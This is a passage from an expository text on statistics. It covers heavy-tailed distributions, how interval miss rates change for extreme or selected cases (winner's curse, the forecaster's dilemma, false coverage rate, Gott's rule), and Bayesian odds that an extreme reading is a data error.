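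The tail of the distribution determines how much higher the rarer floods are. If yearly peaks were normally distributed, the 100-year level would be 2.3 standard deviations above the mean and the 1,000-year level 3.1. If they followed a power law with exponent 2, the 1,000-year level would be 3.2 times as high as the 100-year level.

Taleb warns against treating the worst event so far as the worst possible, and names the mistake after Lucretius, the Roman poet who wrote that a man takes the biggest river he has seen for the biggest there is. If floods in different years are independent and the river doesn't change, each of 101 years is equally likely to have the highest flood, so the chance that next year breaks a 100-year record is 1 in 101, whether the tail is thin or heavy. But if flood heights follow a power law with exponent 2, floods that break the record will on average be twice as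 high as the old record. Among normally distributed heights, men taller than 197 centimetres exceed that height by an average of only 1.9 centimetres.

F(x)^n assumes that the values are independent, which counting records can also help check. Independent values should set about 10 records in 17,000 days, whatever their distribution. Over a period of that length, Taleb counted 9 record losses in the S&P 500 share index but 16 record gains. Randomly reordering the returns produced that many record gains only about one time in 40, so the largest gains were probably not independent.

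### How often an interval misses, and how far

An interval between the true 1st and 99th percentiles misses 2 percent of the time whether the tails are thin or heavy, but the misses can be much farther outside the interval when the tails are heavy. For normally distributed heights, the average miss is 2.4 centimetres beyond the end of the interval. With the Student-t distribution, the interval would run from 157 to 193 centimetres, and the average miss would be about 10 centimetres beyond its end.

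Forecasters often don't know the true percentiles, so they take the standard deviation and multiply it by a number from the normal curve, such as 2.326 for a 98 percent interval. The miss rate then depends on the tail as well. For the Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the chance of lying more than c from the mean is

1 − (2/π) × [arctan c + c / (1 + c²)],

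where the arctangent is in radians. Putting in the normal multipliers gives the last column of the table.

| Stated level | Normal multiplier | Expected misses | Misses with the Student-t distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.67 | 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 1.64 | 10% | 6.5% |
| 95% | 1.96 | 5% | 4.3% |
| 98% | 2.33 | 2% | 2.7% |
| 99.9% | 3.29 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 99.99994% | 5.00 | 0.00006% | 0.3% |

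The intervals miss too rarely at 90 percent, a little too often at 98 and eleven times too often at 99.9, with the change at about 96.4 percent. This happens because the Student-t and normal distributions have the same variance, the average squared distance from the mean. In the Student-t, the 0.6 percent of values more than 4 standard deviations out supply 31 percent of the variance. In the normal, values that far out supply 0.1 percent of it. To keep the total the same, most of the other Student-t values must lie closer to the mean. Taleb describes this as probability moving from the "shoulders" of the curve to the middle and the tails.

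A forecaster's good record with 90 percent intervals is therefore weak evidence that their 99.9 percent intervals are reliable. At 98 percent, counting misses would hardly reveal the problem, since the expected number in 50 forecasts rises only from 1 to 1.4. The distances of the misses are more informative. When the normal interval misses, the value now lies on average 9 centimetres beyond its end, and the average interval score, which penalises both width and the distance of misses, rises from 37.3 to 57.3.

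Changing variability can produce a similar pattern without a heavy tail. Taleb illustrates this with a quantity that is always normal but switches at random between a low variance and a high one. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.71 half the time and 1.22 the other half, which gives an overall standard deviation of 1. Normal 90 percent intervals then miss 10.0 percent of the time, 98 percent intervals miss 2.9 percent of the time, and 99.9 percent intervals miss 0.36 percent of the time. Far enough out, this tail is as thin as the wider normal curve's, so too many misses at high confidence levels don't prove that the tail is heavy.

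### When scientific measurements disagree

Scientists usually report a measurement with a standard uncertainty, which is meant to be the standard deviation of its error. In *Not Normal*, Bailey (2017) checked how well these uncertainties predict disagreements, using 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities, each measured at least five times. The data came from medical trials, nuclear physics, particle physics and interlaboratory comparisons, in which several laboratories measure the same thing, such as the age of an archaeological sample, without knowing each other's results.

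The true values are mostly unknown, so Bailey compared the measurements of each quantity in pairs. For two measurements x₁ and x₂ with standard uncertainties u₁ and u₂, the disagreement is

|x₁ − x₂| / √(u₁² + u₂²).

Results of 80 ± 3 and 100 ± 4 differ by 20, which is 4 times their combined standard uncertainty of 5. If errors are independent and normal and the stated uncertainties are right, 4.6 percent of pairs of results for the same quantity should differ by more than 2 combined standard uncertainties, and about one pair in 1.7 million by more than 5.

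| Field | Pairs more than 2 apart | Pairs more than 5 apart | Degrees of freedom of the best-fitting Student-t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 18% | 2.0% | 3.3 |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% | 2.8 |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% | 2.0 |
| Interlaboratory comparisons | 35% | 12% | 1.6 |
| Normal distribution | 4.6% | 0.00006% | No limit |

Student-t distributions fitted the data far better than the other shapes Bailey tried. A Student-t distribution with fewer degrees of freedom has a heavier tail, and with 2 or fewer its variance is infinite.

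Understating every uncertainty by the same factor could not produce these figures. In medicine, a factor of about 1.5 would account for the 18 percent of pairs that were more than 2 standard uncertainties apart, but it would put only 0.08 percent more than 5 apart, and the observed share was 2 percent. Bailey also rules out a preference for publishing striking results, because journals would have to reject millions of studies with normal errors for each false result they published at 5 standard uncertainties. Old, crude work was not the cause either, since 93 percent of the interlaboratory data was less than 16 years old.

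These are percentages of pairs, though, and one bad measurement makes every pair that includes it disagree. If one laboratory in ten is badly wrong, 9 of the 45 pairs, or 20 percent, disagree. The 12 percent for interlaboratory comparisons could therefore come from about 6 percent of the measurements, and the 2 percent for medicine from about 1 percent. Some medical disagreements reflect differences between the trials rather than errors. The largest disagreement was over fever rates after two kinds of whooping cough vaccine, and Bailey thinks the trials probably studied different populations and defined fever and other minor reactions differently.

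Some of the errors had simple causes. In a comparison of radioactivity in water, one laboratory reported 139,352 ± 0.82 becquerels per kilogram when the true value was about 31. Other causes took years to find. *Why outliers are good for science* (Bailey, 2018) describes a 1996 measurement of Newton's gravitational constant by Germany's national measurement institute that was 65 standard uncertainties from the current official value. The probable cause, an overlooked electrical property of a new component, took eight years to identify.

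Bailey explains the shape of the tail by how scientists look for mistakes. They repeat a measurement with different equipment, people or conditions, and investigate when the results disagree. This tends to catch the largest errors, but it misses some because the checks share a flaw. If errors of all sizes occur and only a few checks are independent, the remaining errors roughly follow a Student-t distribution with few degrees of freedom. This is plausible, but Bailey had to assume the distribution of error sizes before checking.

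Careful comparison can make the tail much lighter. When six leading national laboratories measured physical standards such as mass and length, the best fit had about 10 degrees of freedom. With that fit, about 0.05 percent of pairs should be more than 5 apart. When the same laboratories did chemical analyses, the best fit had about 2 degrees of freedom.

Close agreement can also be misleading. Robert Millikan and his students published consistent values for the electron's charge for a decade after 1913, but they had all used a slightly wrong figure for the viscosity of air. The error was discovered only after other researchers measured the charge with X-rays.

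### Judging whether a tail is heavy

The usual first step is to plot the share of members above each value, with both axes on a logarithmic scale. A power law gives a straight line whose slope is minus the tail exponent, while normal and exponential distributions curve downwards. *Probability Distributions in Complex Systems* (2007) recommends a second plot with only the vertical axis logarithmic, on which an exponential tail is straight. A tail that curves downwards on the first plot but flattens out on the second is heavier than an exponential and lighter than a power law.

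A straight-looking line is weak evidence of a power law. In an example from *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science*, a straight line accounted for 96 percent of the variation on a plot of simulated data that did not follow a power law. The slope of such a line can also be badly wrong (*Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution*). Clauset and colleagues drew 10,000 values from a power law with a tail exponent of 1.5. Lines fitted to histograms of the data gave exponents of about 0.4 and 0.2, depending on bar width.

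Their preferred method, maximum likelihood, gave 1.50 with a standard error of 0.02. For k values above a threshold u, it estimates the tail exponent as

k / [ln(x₁/u) + ln(x₂/u) + … + ln(x_k/u)].

The Hill estimate of the tail exponent is k, the number of values above a threshold, divided by the sum of the logarithms of those values' ratios to the threshold. Its standard error is roughly the estimate divided by √k. Suppose five values exceed a threshold of 100: 110, 130, 150, 200 and 400. The logarithms of their ratios to 100 add up to 2.84, so the estimate is 5/2.84, or 1.76, with a standard error of 0.79. Five values are too few to show whether the exponent is above 2, where the variance becomes finite. Clauset and colleagues suggest using at least 50.

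If the threshold is too low, the estimate includes ordinary members that don't follow the power law, and if it is too high, few values remain. Clauset and colleagues choose the threshold above which the fitted curve most closely matches the data.

The mean excess, the average amount by which values above a threshold exceed it, is easier to interpret. For normal heights it shrinks as the threshold rises, from 2.4 centimetres at a threshold of 191 to 1.9 at 197. For an exponential distribution it stays the same. For a power law with exponent a greater than 1, the mean excess over a threshold u is u/(a − 1), which grows in proportion to u. With an exponent of 2, members above 10 times the minimum therefore average 20 times the minimum. The mean excess becomes erratic at high thresholds, where it may depend on two or three values.

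Taleb applied a version of this test to the S&P 500 and found that the average size of losses beyond a threshold grew in proportion to the threshold. He also checked how much a single value contributes to a total. When he raised every daily price change over 56 years to the fourth power, one day accounted for 79 percent of the sum. If the changes were normally distributed, the largest of 10,000 should contribute about 0.8 percent.

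### Why small samples hide a heavy tail

Heavy tails are hard to detect because the extreme values that reveal them are rare. In the Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, only about one value in 160 is more than 4 standard deviations from the mean. A sample of 100 has a 54 percent chance of containing no such value.

Such a sample also understates the standard deviation, because the missing values supply so much of the variance. If the sample contains nothing beyond 4 standard deviations, its standard deviation will typically be about 0.84 of the true figure. A forecaster who uses it for normal 98 percent intervals will miss about 4.3 percent of the time, instead of the 2.7 percent that the shape of the tail alone would cause.

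Formal tests have the same difficulty. Clauset and colleagues drew samples from a power law, an exponential distribution and a lognormal, in which the logarithm of the value is normally distributed. With 100 values, all three looked roughly straight on logarithmic axes, and on average their test did not reject a power law for any of them. It took larger samples to rule out a power law for the exponential and the lognormal. Even a large data set may not be enough, because the test depends on the number of values in the tail. Only 580 of the 19,447 American places, for example, were used in the power-law fit.

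### Power law or lognormal

Researchers have reported power laws in many kinds of data, from wars to web traffic, and Clauset and colleagues tested 24 of these claims. They compared each data set with artificial ones drawn from its best-fitting power law, and rejected the power law if no more than 10 percent of the artificial sets fitted at least as badly as the real one. They rejected it for seven data sets, including earthquakes, forest fires and the wealth of the richest Americans, but did not reject it for the other 17, which included city populations, deaths in terrorist attacks and the intensity of wars.

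A power law could pass without being the best description. A direct comparison ruled out the lognormal for only one data set, the sizes of files sent over the web, which the power law also fitted poorly. Clauset and colleagues found the power law truly convincing for only one data set, the frequencies of words in *Moby Dick*. For nearly a dozen others, a power law that eventually bends down into an exponential tail fitted better than a pure one. Physical limits make such a bend likely, since a city, for example, cannot have more people than its country.

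*Formalization of the generalized Pareto principle and structural typicality of the 20/80-rule* (2026) returned to this collection and kept only six cases in which a power law was plausible over the full range.

The choice of distribution makes little difference within the range of most data but an enormous one beyond it. For example, a lognormal can match a power law with a minimum of 1 and an exponent of 2 at the values that one member in 100 and one in 1,000 exceed, yet differ greatly from it at more extreme values.

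| Share of members above the value | Power law | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 32 | 32 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 82 |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | 390 |
| 1 in a billion | 32,000 | 2,500 |

It would be hard to tell 82 from 100 using a sample of 10,000, because the sample's largest value varies by chance far more than the difference between them. But at one in a billion, the two curves differ by a factor of 12.

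Taleb thinks it is irresponsible to model share returns with anything but a power law, because the alternatives understate the largest losses. Clauset and colleagues want evidence against the competing curves before anyone claims a power law, although they accept that engineers planning for rare overloads may only need to know that the tail is heavy. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Taleb is concerned with preparing for losses and Clauset and colleagues with what the data can establish.

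Assuming the heavier tail is risky when judging a startling figure, however, because it makes almost any error look believable. It is better to calculate the chance of such a figure under both curves. Suppose the largest value reported in a population of a million is 500. The chance of a maximum at least that large is 98 percent under the power law and 35 percent under the lognormal, so the figure is unremarkable either way. If the reported value is 5,000, the chance is 4 percent under the power law but about 1 in 18,000 under the lognormal. In that case, the figure's size alone can't show whether it is an error, and the next step is to check how it was measured and recorded.

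## Why intervals fail more often for members picked out as extreme

When we pick out a member of a population because its measured value is extreme, the error in that measurement probably helped to make it extreme. A method whose intervals miss exactly 2 percent of the time over the whole population can therefore miss far more often for members picked this way. The miss rate for extreme members depends on whether we choose them by their measurements, their true values or some other metric.

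### Pupils with very high scores

Suppose many pupils take a test, and their true abilities are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each pupil's score x is their ability plus an independent error with the same distribution. The 98 percent confidence interval for the ability is x ± 2.33. It misses when the error is larger than 2.33 in either direction, which happens for 2 percent of pupils.

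Some pupils who scored 4 have an ability of 3 and an error of 1, and others have an ability of 1 and an error of 3. Because abilities and errors have the same distribution, each supplies half the score on average. By Bayes' rule, the abilities of pupils who scored x are normally distributed with mean x/2 and variance 1/2, or a standard deviation of 0.71. For a score of 4, the mean ability is 2 and the interval runs from 1.67 to 6.33. Its lower end is 0.46 standard deviations below the mean ability, so 32 percent of these pupils have abilities below the interval.

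| Score | Pupils at least this far from 0 | Intervals that miss at this score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 48% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 16% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 3.4% | 12% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 32% |
| 5 | 0.04% | 60% |

Among the 2 percent of pupils with the most extreme scores, 27 percent of the intervals miss. Among everyone else only 1.5 percent do, so the overall miss rate is 2 percent.

If the pupils who scored 4 take a second test of the same kind, they will average about 2, and only one in 20 will score 4 or more again. This drop, called regression to the mean, occurs because their first errors were mostly positive and their second errors will average zero, while their ability hasn't changed. An interval of ±2.33 around the second score misses 2 percent of the time, because the second error didn't affect which pupils were chosen.

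Researchers who estimate thousands of quantities and report the largest have the same problem, which they call the winner's curse. Morrison and Simon (2017), in *Rank conditional coverage and confidence intervals in high dimensional problems*, simulated 1,000 estimates with 90 percent intervals. When every true value was zero, coverage was about 0 percent for the 65 most extreme estimates and about 100 percent for those near the middle. With 98 percent intervals, about 20 would miss, always those around the most extreme estimates.

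In another of their settings, true values were spread like the pupils' abilities, and the most extreme of 1,000 estimates is typically about 4.65 from zero. Half of the members with such an estimate have true values below 2.33, the lower end of the 98 percent interval, so the interval misses about half the time.

### Moving the interval towards the mean

To get 98 percent coverage at every score, we can use the distribution of abilities among pupils with that score. The interval is then x/2 ± 2.33 × 0.71, or x/2 ± 1.645. For a score of 4 it runs from 0.36 to 3.64. This interval is 29 percent narrower than the ordinary one because it uses what we know about pupils in general as well as the score.

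Moving an estimate towards the mean in this way is called shrinkage. If the true values have mean m and variance V, and the errors have variance E, the centre of the interval is

m + (x − m) × V / (V + E),

and the variance around it is VE / (V + E). The amount of shrinkage depends on how large the errors are compared with the real differences between members. Heights with a standard deviation of 7 centimetres, measured with an error of 1 centimetre, need very little. A man measured at 196 centimetres is probably about 195.6.

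This is a credible interval, so it is only as reliable as its prior. The prior's variance is often easy to find. Here the pupils' scores have a variance of 2 and the test's errors account for 1, so the variance of ability is 1. It is harder to know which population a member belongs to. If a pupil scored 4 at a selective school, where the mean ability is 2 and the spread is the same, the score should be shrunk towards 2, which gives an estimate of 3.

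The shapes of the tails matter even more for very extreme scores. For a score of 8, the normal formula gives an ability of 4. If abilities had a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, scaled to the same standard deviation, and errors were normal, the most likely ability would be about 7.5. If instead the errors had that Student-t distribution and abilities were normal, the most likely ability would be about 0.5.

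Shrinkage also causes poor coverage for a new group of pupils. If a pupil's true ability is 3, the shrunken interval contains it only when the pupil scores at least 2.71, so the interval misses for 39 percent of such pupils. The ordinary interval misses for 2 percent of pupils at every ability.

| Pupils | Misses with x ± 2.33 | Misses with x/2 ± 1.645 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2% | 2% |
| The 2 percent with the most extreme scores | 27% | 2% |
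| The 2 percent with the most extreme abilities | 2% | 27% |

The shrunken interval is normally the better choice for judging a high score, because only the score is known, not the ability. But an examiner who selects pupils by their scores and a critic who later selects them by their proven ability can reach opposite conclusions about which method works.

### The forecaster's dilemma

After a crash, a flood or an earthquake, people often ask whether the forecast was any good. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that choosing cases this way makes even an ideal forecaster look bad. In the paper's example, the outcome is the sum of a part the forecaster knows, with a variance of 1/3, and an unpredictable part with a variance of 2/3. The forecaster centres each forecast on the known part and states the remaining uncertainty correctly.

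This forecaster's 98 percent intervals extend 1.90 either side of the centre and miss 2 percent of the time overall. Lerch and colleagues give the distribution of the forecasts that precede any given outcome. From it, we calculate a miss rate of 11 percent for an outcome of 2, 58 percent for an outcome of 3, and 40 percent among the most extreme 2 percent of outcomes. Outcomes that extreme usually have both a large known part and a large part that nobody could have forecast.

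Lerch and colleagues compared this forecaster with a deliberately bad one, the extremist, who adds 2.5 to every forecast. Over all outcomes, the ideal forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the extremist's was 2.51. Among the highest 5 percent of outcomes, the ideal forecaster's average error was 1.35 and the extremist's was 1.16. The extremist's 98 percent intervals missed 77 percent of the time overall, but only about 1 percent of the time among the highest 1 percent of outcomes.

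A forecaster who expects to be questioned only after disasters therefore has a reason to exaggerate. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that nobody checks the forecast if the predicted disaster doesn't happen, so the forecaster isn't penalized for exaggerating. Forecasters can, however, be punished for understating a risk. After the L'Aquila earthquake of 2009, which killed 309 people, an Italian court sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison for failing to warn the public. The scientists were later acquitted.

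Sorting cases by the forecast instead of the outcome is safe. Among the ideal forecaster's most extreme forecasts, the intervals still miss 2 percent of the time. The poor coverage of low-fertility countries discussed earlier is good evidence of a fault, because anyone could have identified those countries in advance. The language models' poor coverage of very large answers is weaker evidence, because QuantSightBench grouped its questions by the true values.

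Someone who cares mainly about extreme outcomes can also use a weighted score, such as a version of the continuous ranked probability score that counts only high thresholds. This score still includes every forecast, so it penalizes a forecaster who habitually predicts disasters for the ones that don't happen.

### Extreme on a related metric

A member chosen for being extreme on one metric is more likely than others to be extreme on a correlated one. Suppose the heights of fathers and sons have a correlation of 0.5, and we choose fathers 196 centimetres tall, three standard deviations above the mean. Their sons average 185.5 centimetres, half as far above the mean. The interval for men in general, 158.7 to 191.3, misses 17 percent of these sons, all of them too tall for it. An interval that accounts for the father's height, 171.4 to 199.6, misses 2 percent of them. Averaged over the most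 extreme 2 percent of fathers, the interval for men in general misses 13 percent of the sons.

This applies to intervals for where a member lies in a population, but a confidence interval for measurement error may be unaffected. If we choose pupils for their extreme scores in music, their mathematics abilities may also be unusual, but the interval around each mathematics score still misses 2 percent of the time if the errors on the two tests are independent. If the pupils took both tests on the same day, a bad cold could lower both scores, and the errors would not be independent.

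### Ten intervals chosen from a thousand

In 2005 Yoav Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli proposed the false coverage rate, a measure for people who calculate many intervals and report only some. It is the expected share of reported intervals that miss, counted as zero when none are reported. *Selective Confidence Intervals for Martingale Regression Model* (2020) quotes their complaint that researchers commonly report selected intervals at the ordinary level, without adjusting for the selection.

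*Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (2008) describes a remedy, which is to raise the confidence level of each reported interval to 1 − Rq/m, where R is the number of intervals selected, m is the number calculated and q is the permitted false coverage rate. For ten members selected from 1,000 with a permitted rate of 2 percent, the level is 1 − 10 × 0.02/1,000, or 99.98 percent, and the interval widens from x ± 2.33 to x ± 3.72. If all 1,000 intervals were this wide, we would expect only 0.2 misses, which is 2 percent of the selected ten even if every miss fell among them.

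For the ten most extreme scores among 1,000 pupils, the ordinary 98 percent intervals miss about 35 percent of the time, compared with about 1.2 percent for the adjusted ones. The adjustment works for any way of selecting members if the estimates are independent, and it doesn't require knowing how abilities are distributed.

That generality makes the intervals wide. For a score of 4, the adjusted interval runs from 0.28 to 7.72, while the shrunken one runs from 0.36 to 3.64. The lower ends are almost the same, so nearly all the extra width is at the top, where it is least needed. Morrison and Simon criticize symmetric widening in general for this, because the largest estimates are more often too high than too low.

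*Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model* (2008) applies the procedure to 10,000 simulated cases. Most had a true value of zero, but a tenth had true values centred on −3 with a standard deviation of 1. At a permitted rate of 5 percent, each of the 566 selected cases gets an interval of about ±2.99 around its estimate, so an estimate of −5 gives −7.99 to −2.01. Someone who knew how the cases were generated would see that this case almost certainly came from the second group and would shrink its estimate towards −3. That gives a 95 percent interval of −5.39 to −2.61, which is less than half as wide.

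The width of the adjusted intervals also depends on how many members the researcher reports. A researcher who cuts the list from ten pupils to five has to widen each interval to ±3.89. *On Selecting and Conditioning in Multiple Testing and Selective Inference* (2022) notes that this gives researchers an incentive to select as many members as possible to get narrower intervals. If the researcher selects all 1,000, the adjustment disappears.

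A guarantee of 98 percent coverage for whatever gets selected would be better, but Morrison and Simon show that this is sometimes impossible. If a researcher reports only intervals that exclude zero, and every true value is zero, then every reported interval is wrong, however wide the method makes them. The false coverage rate avoids this problem because it also averages over the occasions when the researcher reports nothing.

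Morrison and Simon also object that the average can hide poor coverage at the very top of the list. They propose rank conditional coverage, which is calculated separately for the interval around the top-ranked estimate, the second-ranked estimate and so on. A 98 percent guarantee for the top rank applies to whichever estimate comes first in each study, not to a particular gene or pupil that the researcher cared about beforehand.

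### Guaranteed coverage within ranges of outcomes

A forecaster may want 98 percent coverage among extreme outcomes, despite the forecaster's dilemma, because sometimes those are the outcomes that matter. *Bin-Conditional Conformal Prediction of Fatalities from Armed Conflict* (Randahl, Williams and Hegre, 2024) develops a method for forecasting deaths in wars. Most countries have no war deaths in a given month, while a few have thousands. Intervals based on the pooled errors of past forecasts tend to contain too many of the low outcomes and too few of the high ones.

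The method divides the possible outcomes into ranges, called bins, and finds the margin of error separately for past cases in each bin. As an invented example, suppose 98 percent of forecasts were within 60 deaths of the outcome in months with fewer than 100 deaths, and within 400 in months with 100 or more. For a new forecast of 20 deaths, the values in the low bin within 60 of the forecast are 0 to 80, and the values in the high bin within 400 of it are 100 to 420. The forecaster can report both pieces or fill the gap and report 0 to 420.

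If new cases resemble past ones, the interval contains at least 98 percent of the outcomes in each bin. But even a country at peace now has an upper limit of 420 deaths, because the forecaster can't rule out that this is one of the bad months. Randahl and colleagues describe the extra width in their tests as slight, but it can be large when outcomes are hard to predict. In the example from Lerch and colleagues, intervals that contain the outcome 98 percent of the time, whatever its value, could be centred on three times the ideal forecast, but they would be 1.7 times as wide as the ideal forecaster's.

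In *pintervals*, Randahl, Hjort and Williams (2026) provide software for this method and stress that each bin needs enough past cases. A new case's error is equally likely to take any rank among the past errors in its bin, so with n past cases it has a 1/(n + 1) chance of being the largest. That chance falls to 2 percent at 49 cases. Collecting 49 cases in a bin for the most extreme 1 percent of outcomes would take about 4,900 forecasts.

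The software can also group cases by something known in advance, such as the region or the size of the country, which usually widens the intervals less. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that a forecaster can guarantee coverage within groups fixed beforehand, but not at every exact value of a continuous quantity such as income. An exact value has no repeated cases from which to estimate the size of the errors, so the forecaster has to assume something about the distribution, as we did for the pupils.

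### Gott's rule

A rule for predicting how long things will last shows the difference between overall and conditional coverage very clearly. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed it in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). Suppose someone comes across a process at a random moment in its existence. There is a 98 percent chance that this moment is in neither the first 1 percent nor the last 1 percent of its total duration. When 1 percent has passed, the future is 99 times as long as the past, and when 99 percent has passed, it is 1/99 as long. So with 98 percent confidence,

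past / 99 < future < 99 × past.

Gott first used the idea in 1969 at the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. He gave a 50 percent interval of 2⅔ to 24 more years, and the Wall came down 20 years later. The 98 percent interval would have been about a month to 792 years. For the human species, which Gott takes to be 200,000 years old, the 98 percent interval is about 2,000 to 19.8 million more years.

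The rule has a good overall record. Gott (2007), *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, reports that the rule's 95 percent version was right for 295 of the 313 national leaders in power on one day in 1993 and wrong for 17, with one case undecided. That is close to the 16 misses we should expect.

But the rule always fails for observers in the first and last 1 percent. For a person who lives to 80, it is wrong for the first and last 9.6 months and right in between. The rule would give a one-month-old baby at most 99 more months to live. Gott acknowledges that the success rate is lower for very young and very old people, and says the rule works across everyone alive at one time.

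We can calculate the miss rate at each age if we know how long things last. Suppose companies of some kind have the same chance of closing every year and last 100 years on average. Over all the companies open on a random day, the rule's 98 percent intervals miss 2 percent of the time. But the miss rate is 1 percent for 100-year-old companies, 5 percent for 500-year-old ones, and 37 percent for one-year-old ones.

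### Caves's wager on old dogs

The physicist Carlton Caves thought this made the rule useless for most predictions. In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), he argues that the 98 percent holds for a process whose age the observer doesn't know. Learning the age rules out any shorter total duration, and how likely each longer duration is then depends on how long such processes usually last. In one of his examples, a prisoner knows that a timer will release poison gas after 30 minutes and sees that 20 have passed. Gott's rule gives a two-in-three chance of at least 10 more minutes, but the prisoner knows that exactly 10 remain.

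Caves then offered Gott a bet on six dogs, all more than ten years old, from the 24 owned by members of Caves's university department. By Gott's rule, each of the six had an even chance of living to twice its age. Caves offered to bet $1,000 on each dog that it wouldn't, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour. *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) gives Gott's expected winnings as $3,000 if the rule was right, correcting an earlier figure of $6,000. Gott declined. All six dogs had died by 2008, before any could have doubled its age. The rule gave that result a probability of 1 in 64.

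Gott replied that the rule should be applied to a random dog or to all 24, not to just the oldest or youngest, which are "special by definition". He expected the 95 percent version to be right for at least 22 of the 24. He was right about the rule's overall coverage, but he gave up the claim that matters to a dog's owner, who knows the dog's age and wants a prediction for that dog.

Other critics attacked the argument itself. Bostrom argues in *The Doomsday Argument* that a terrorist planning to blow up Stonehenge tonight would be foolish to predict its future from its age. Monton and Roush (2001), in *Gott's Doomsday Argument*, object that Gott assumes without justification that the human race won't last forever. Gott needs the assumption because an endless process has no first 1 percent for an observer to fall outside. They also argue that Gott's predictions are weaker than they seem, that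 some versions of the argument conflict with Bayesian updating, and that the argument refutes itself.

Bradley Monton later changed his mind and called Gott's argument "mostly right" for people with no other information. In *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, Monton and Kierland defend it with the example of a visitor who knows nothing about geysers and finds two erupting, one that started minutes ago and one that started years ago. It seems reasonable to expect the second to continue for longer.

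They also explain that the rule applies only to an observer who has no sign of being at a special moment and no idea of the usual duration. A wedding guest shouldn't predict, one minute into the marriage, that it will last at most 99 more minutes, because the guest was invited to see the beginning. A stranger who happens to walk past the church shouldn't predict this either, because everyone knows roughly how long marriages last.

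Caves accepts the rule in that case. His calculation gives 98 percent coverage at every age if processes now under way are as likely to last 10 to 100 years in total as 100 to 1,000, and so on at every scale. Monton and Kierland defend the same assumption, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about how often people know so little about a process's duration. Anyone who has owned a dog, for example, knows more than that about how long dogs live.

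## Deciding whether an extreme case signals an error

As with the man of 193 centimetres, a reading far outside its interval has three possible explanations: a genuine rare value, a data error or a model error. To compare them, we need to know how likely each was before anyone saw the reading, and how often each would produce such a reading. Bayes' rule multiplies these two numbers, and the explanation with the largest product is the most probable.

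### A reading six standard deviations out

Suppose a buoy measures sea temperature. Its readings vary around the seasonal average with a standard deviation of 1 degree, and one reading is 6 degrees above that average. Past checks found that 1 reading in 1,000 is a data error, and that an erroneous reading is equally likely to fall anywhere within 50 degrees of the average.

The errors are spread evenly over 100 degrees, so 1 percent of them fall in any one-degree stretch. The probability that a record is an error and reads near 6 degrees is therefore 0.001 × 0.01, or 0.00001, per degree. If true temperatures follow a normal distribution, the matching probability for a correct record is 0.999 times the height of the normal curve at 6, or about 0.0000000061 per degree. The odds favour an error by about 1,600 to 1.

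Now suppose that true temperatures follow a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation. The height of that curve at x is

2 / [π(1 + x²)²],

or 0.00046 at 6 degrees. The odds now favour a genuine value by about 46 to 1. The reading and the error rate are the same as before, so the whole reversal comes from the shape of the tail, where the buoy has hardly any data.

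Forecasters are usually uncertain of the distribution's shape, so the comparison has to include model error as a separate explanation. Suppose the forecaster used the normal curve but thought there was some chance that the Student-t was right. The table shows how that chance changes the conclusion about the reading.

| Chance given beforehand to the Student-t | Data error | Genuine value, normal curve wrong | Genuine value, normal curve right |
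|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95.5% | 4.4% | 0.06% |
| 1% | 68% | 32% | 0.04% |
| 10% | 18% | 82% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 4% | 96% | 0.001% |

A rare draw from the assumed normal distribution is a poor explanation in every row. The main alternatives are a data error and a model error, which are equally probable when the forecaster's prior probability for the Student-t is about 2.2 percent. The forecaster has to base this prior on the other readings and on knowledge of the sea. Raising it because of the 6-degree reading, and then using it to judge the same reading, counts the evidence twice.

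### Changing the assumptions

The next table keeps the error rate at 1 in 1,000 and moves the reading.

| Distance from the average | Normal population | Student-t population |
|---|---|---|
| 4 degrees | 13 to 1 for genuine | 220 to 1 for genuine |
| 5 degrees | 7 to 1 for error | 94 to 1 for genuine |
| 6 degrees | 1,600 to 1 for error | 46 to 1 for genuine |
| 10 degrees | 10^17 to 1 for error | 6 to 1 for genuine |
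| 20 degrees | 10^82 to 1 for error | 2.5 to 1 for error |

The odds of an error are even at 4.6 degrees for the normal curve and at 15.8 degrees for the Student-t. With a heavy tail, the point at which we should suspect an error is therefore further out, but it still exists as long as the errors extend further than the tail.

The odds that an extreme value is an error depend less on the assumed error rate than on the shape of the distribution's tail. If 1 record in 100 were wrong instead of 1 in 1,000, the odds at 6 degrees would be about 17,000 to 1 in favor of an error under the normal curve, but still nearly 5 to 1 in favor of a genuine value under the Student-t. If only one record in a million were wrong, the odds under the normal curve would still favor an error, but only by 1.6 to 1.

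The even spread of errors is an assumption we make when we don't know what usually goes wrong. Real mistakes tend to cluster around particular sizes. If the sea is normally 10 degrees Celsius, a technician who enters a Fahrenheit reading as Celsius will record about 50, which is 40 degrees too high. A reading 40 degrees too high should therefore raise suspicion of that mistake, while a reading 6 degrees too high should not.

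### A second thermometer

Another measurement is the quickest way to check whether the reading is an error. Suppose the buoy carries a second thermometer that also gives an erroneous reading 1 time in 1,000, independently of the first, with errors spread over the same 100-degree range. It agrees with the first to within 0.1 degrees. If the first reading was an error, the second must also be an error and happen to fall within 0.1 degrees of it, which has a probability of 0.001 × 0.2/100, or 2 in a million. Under the normal curve, this agreement changes the odds from 1,600 to 1 for an error to about 300 to 1 for a genuine value.

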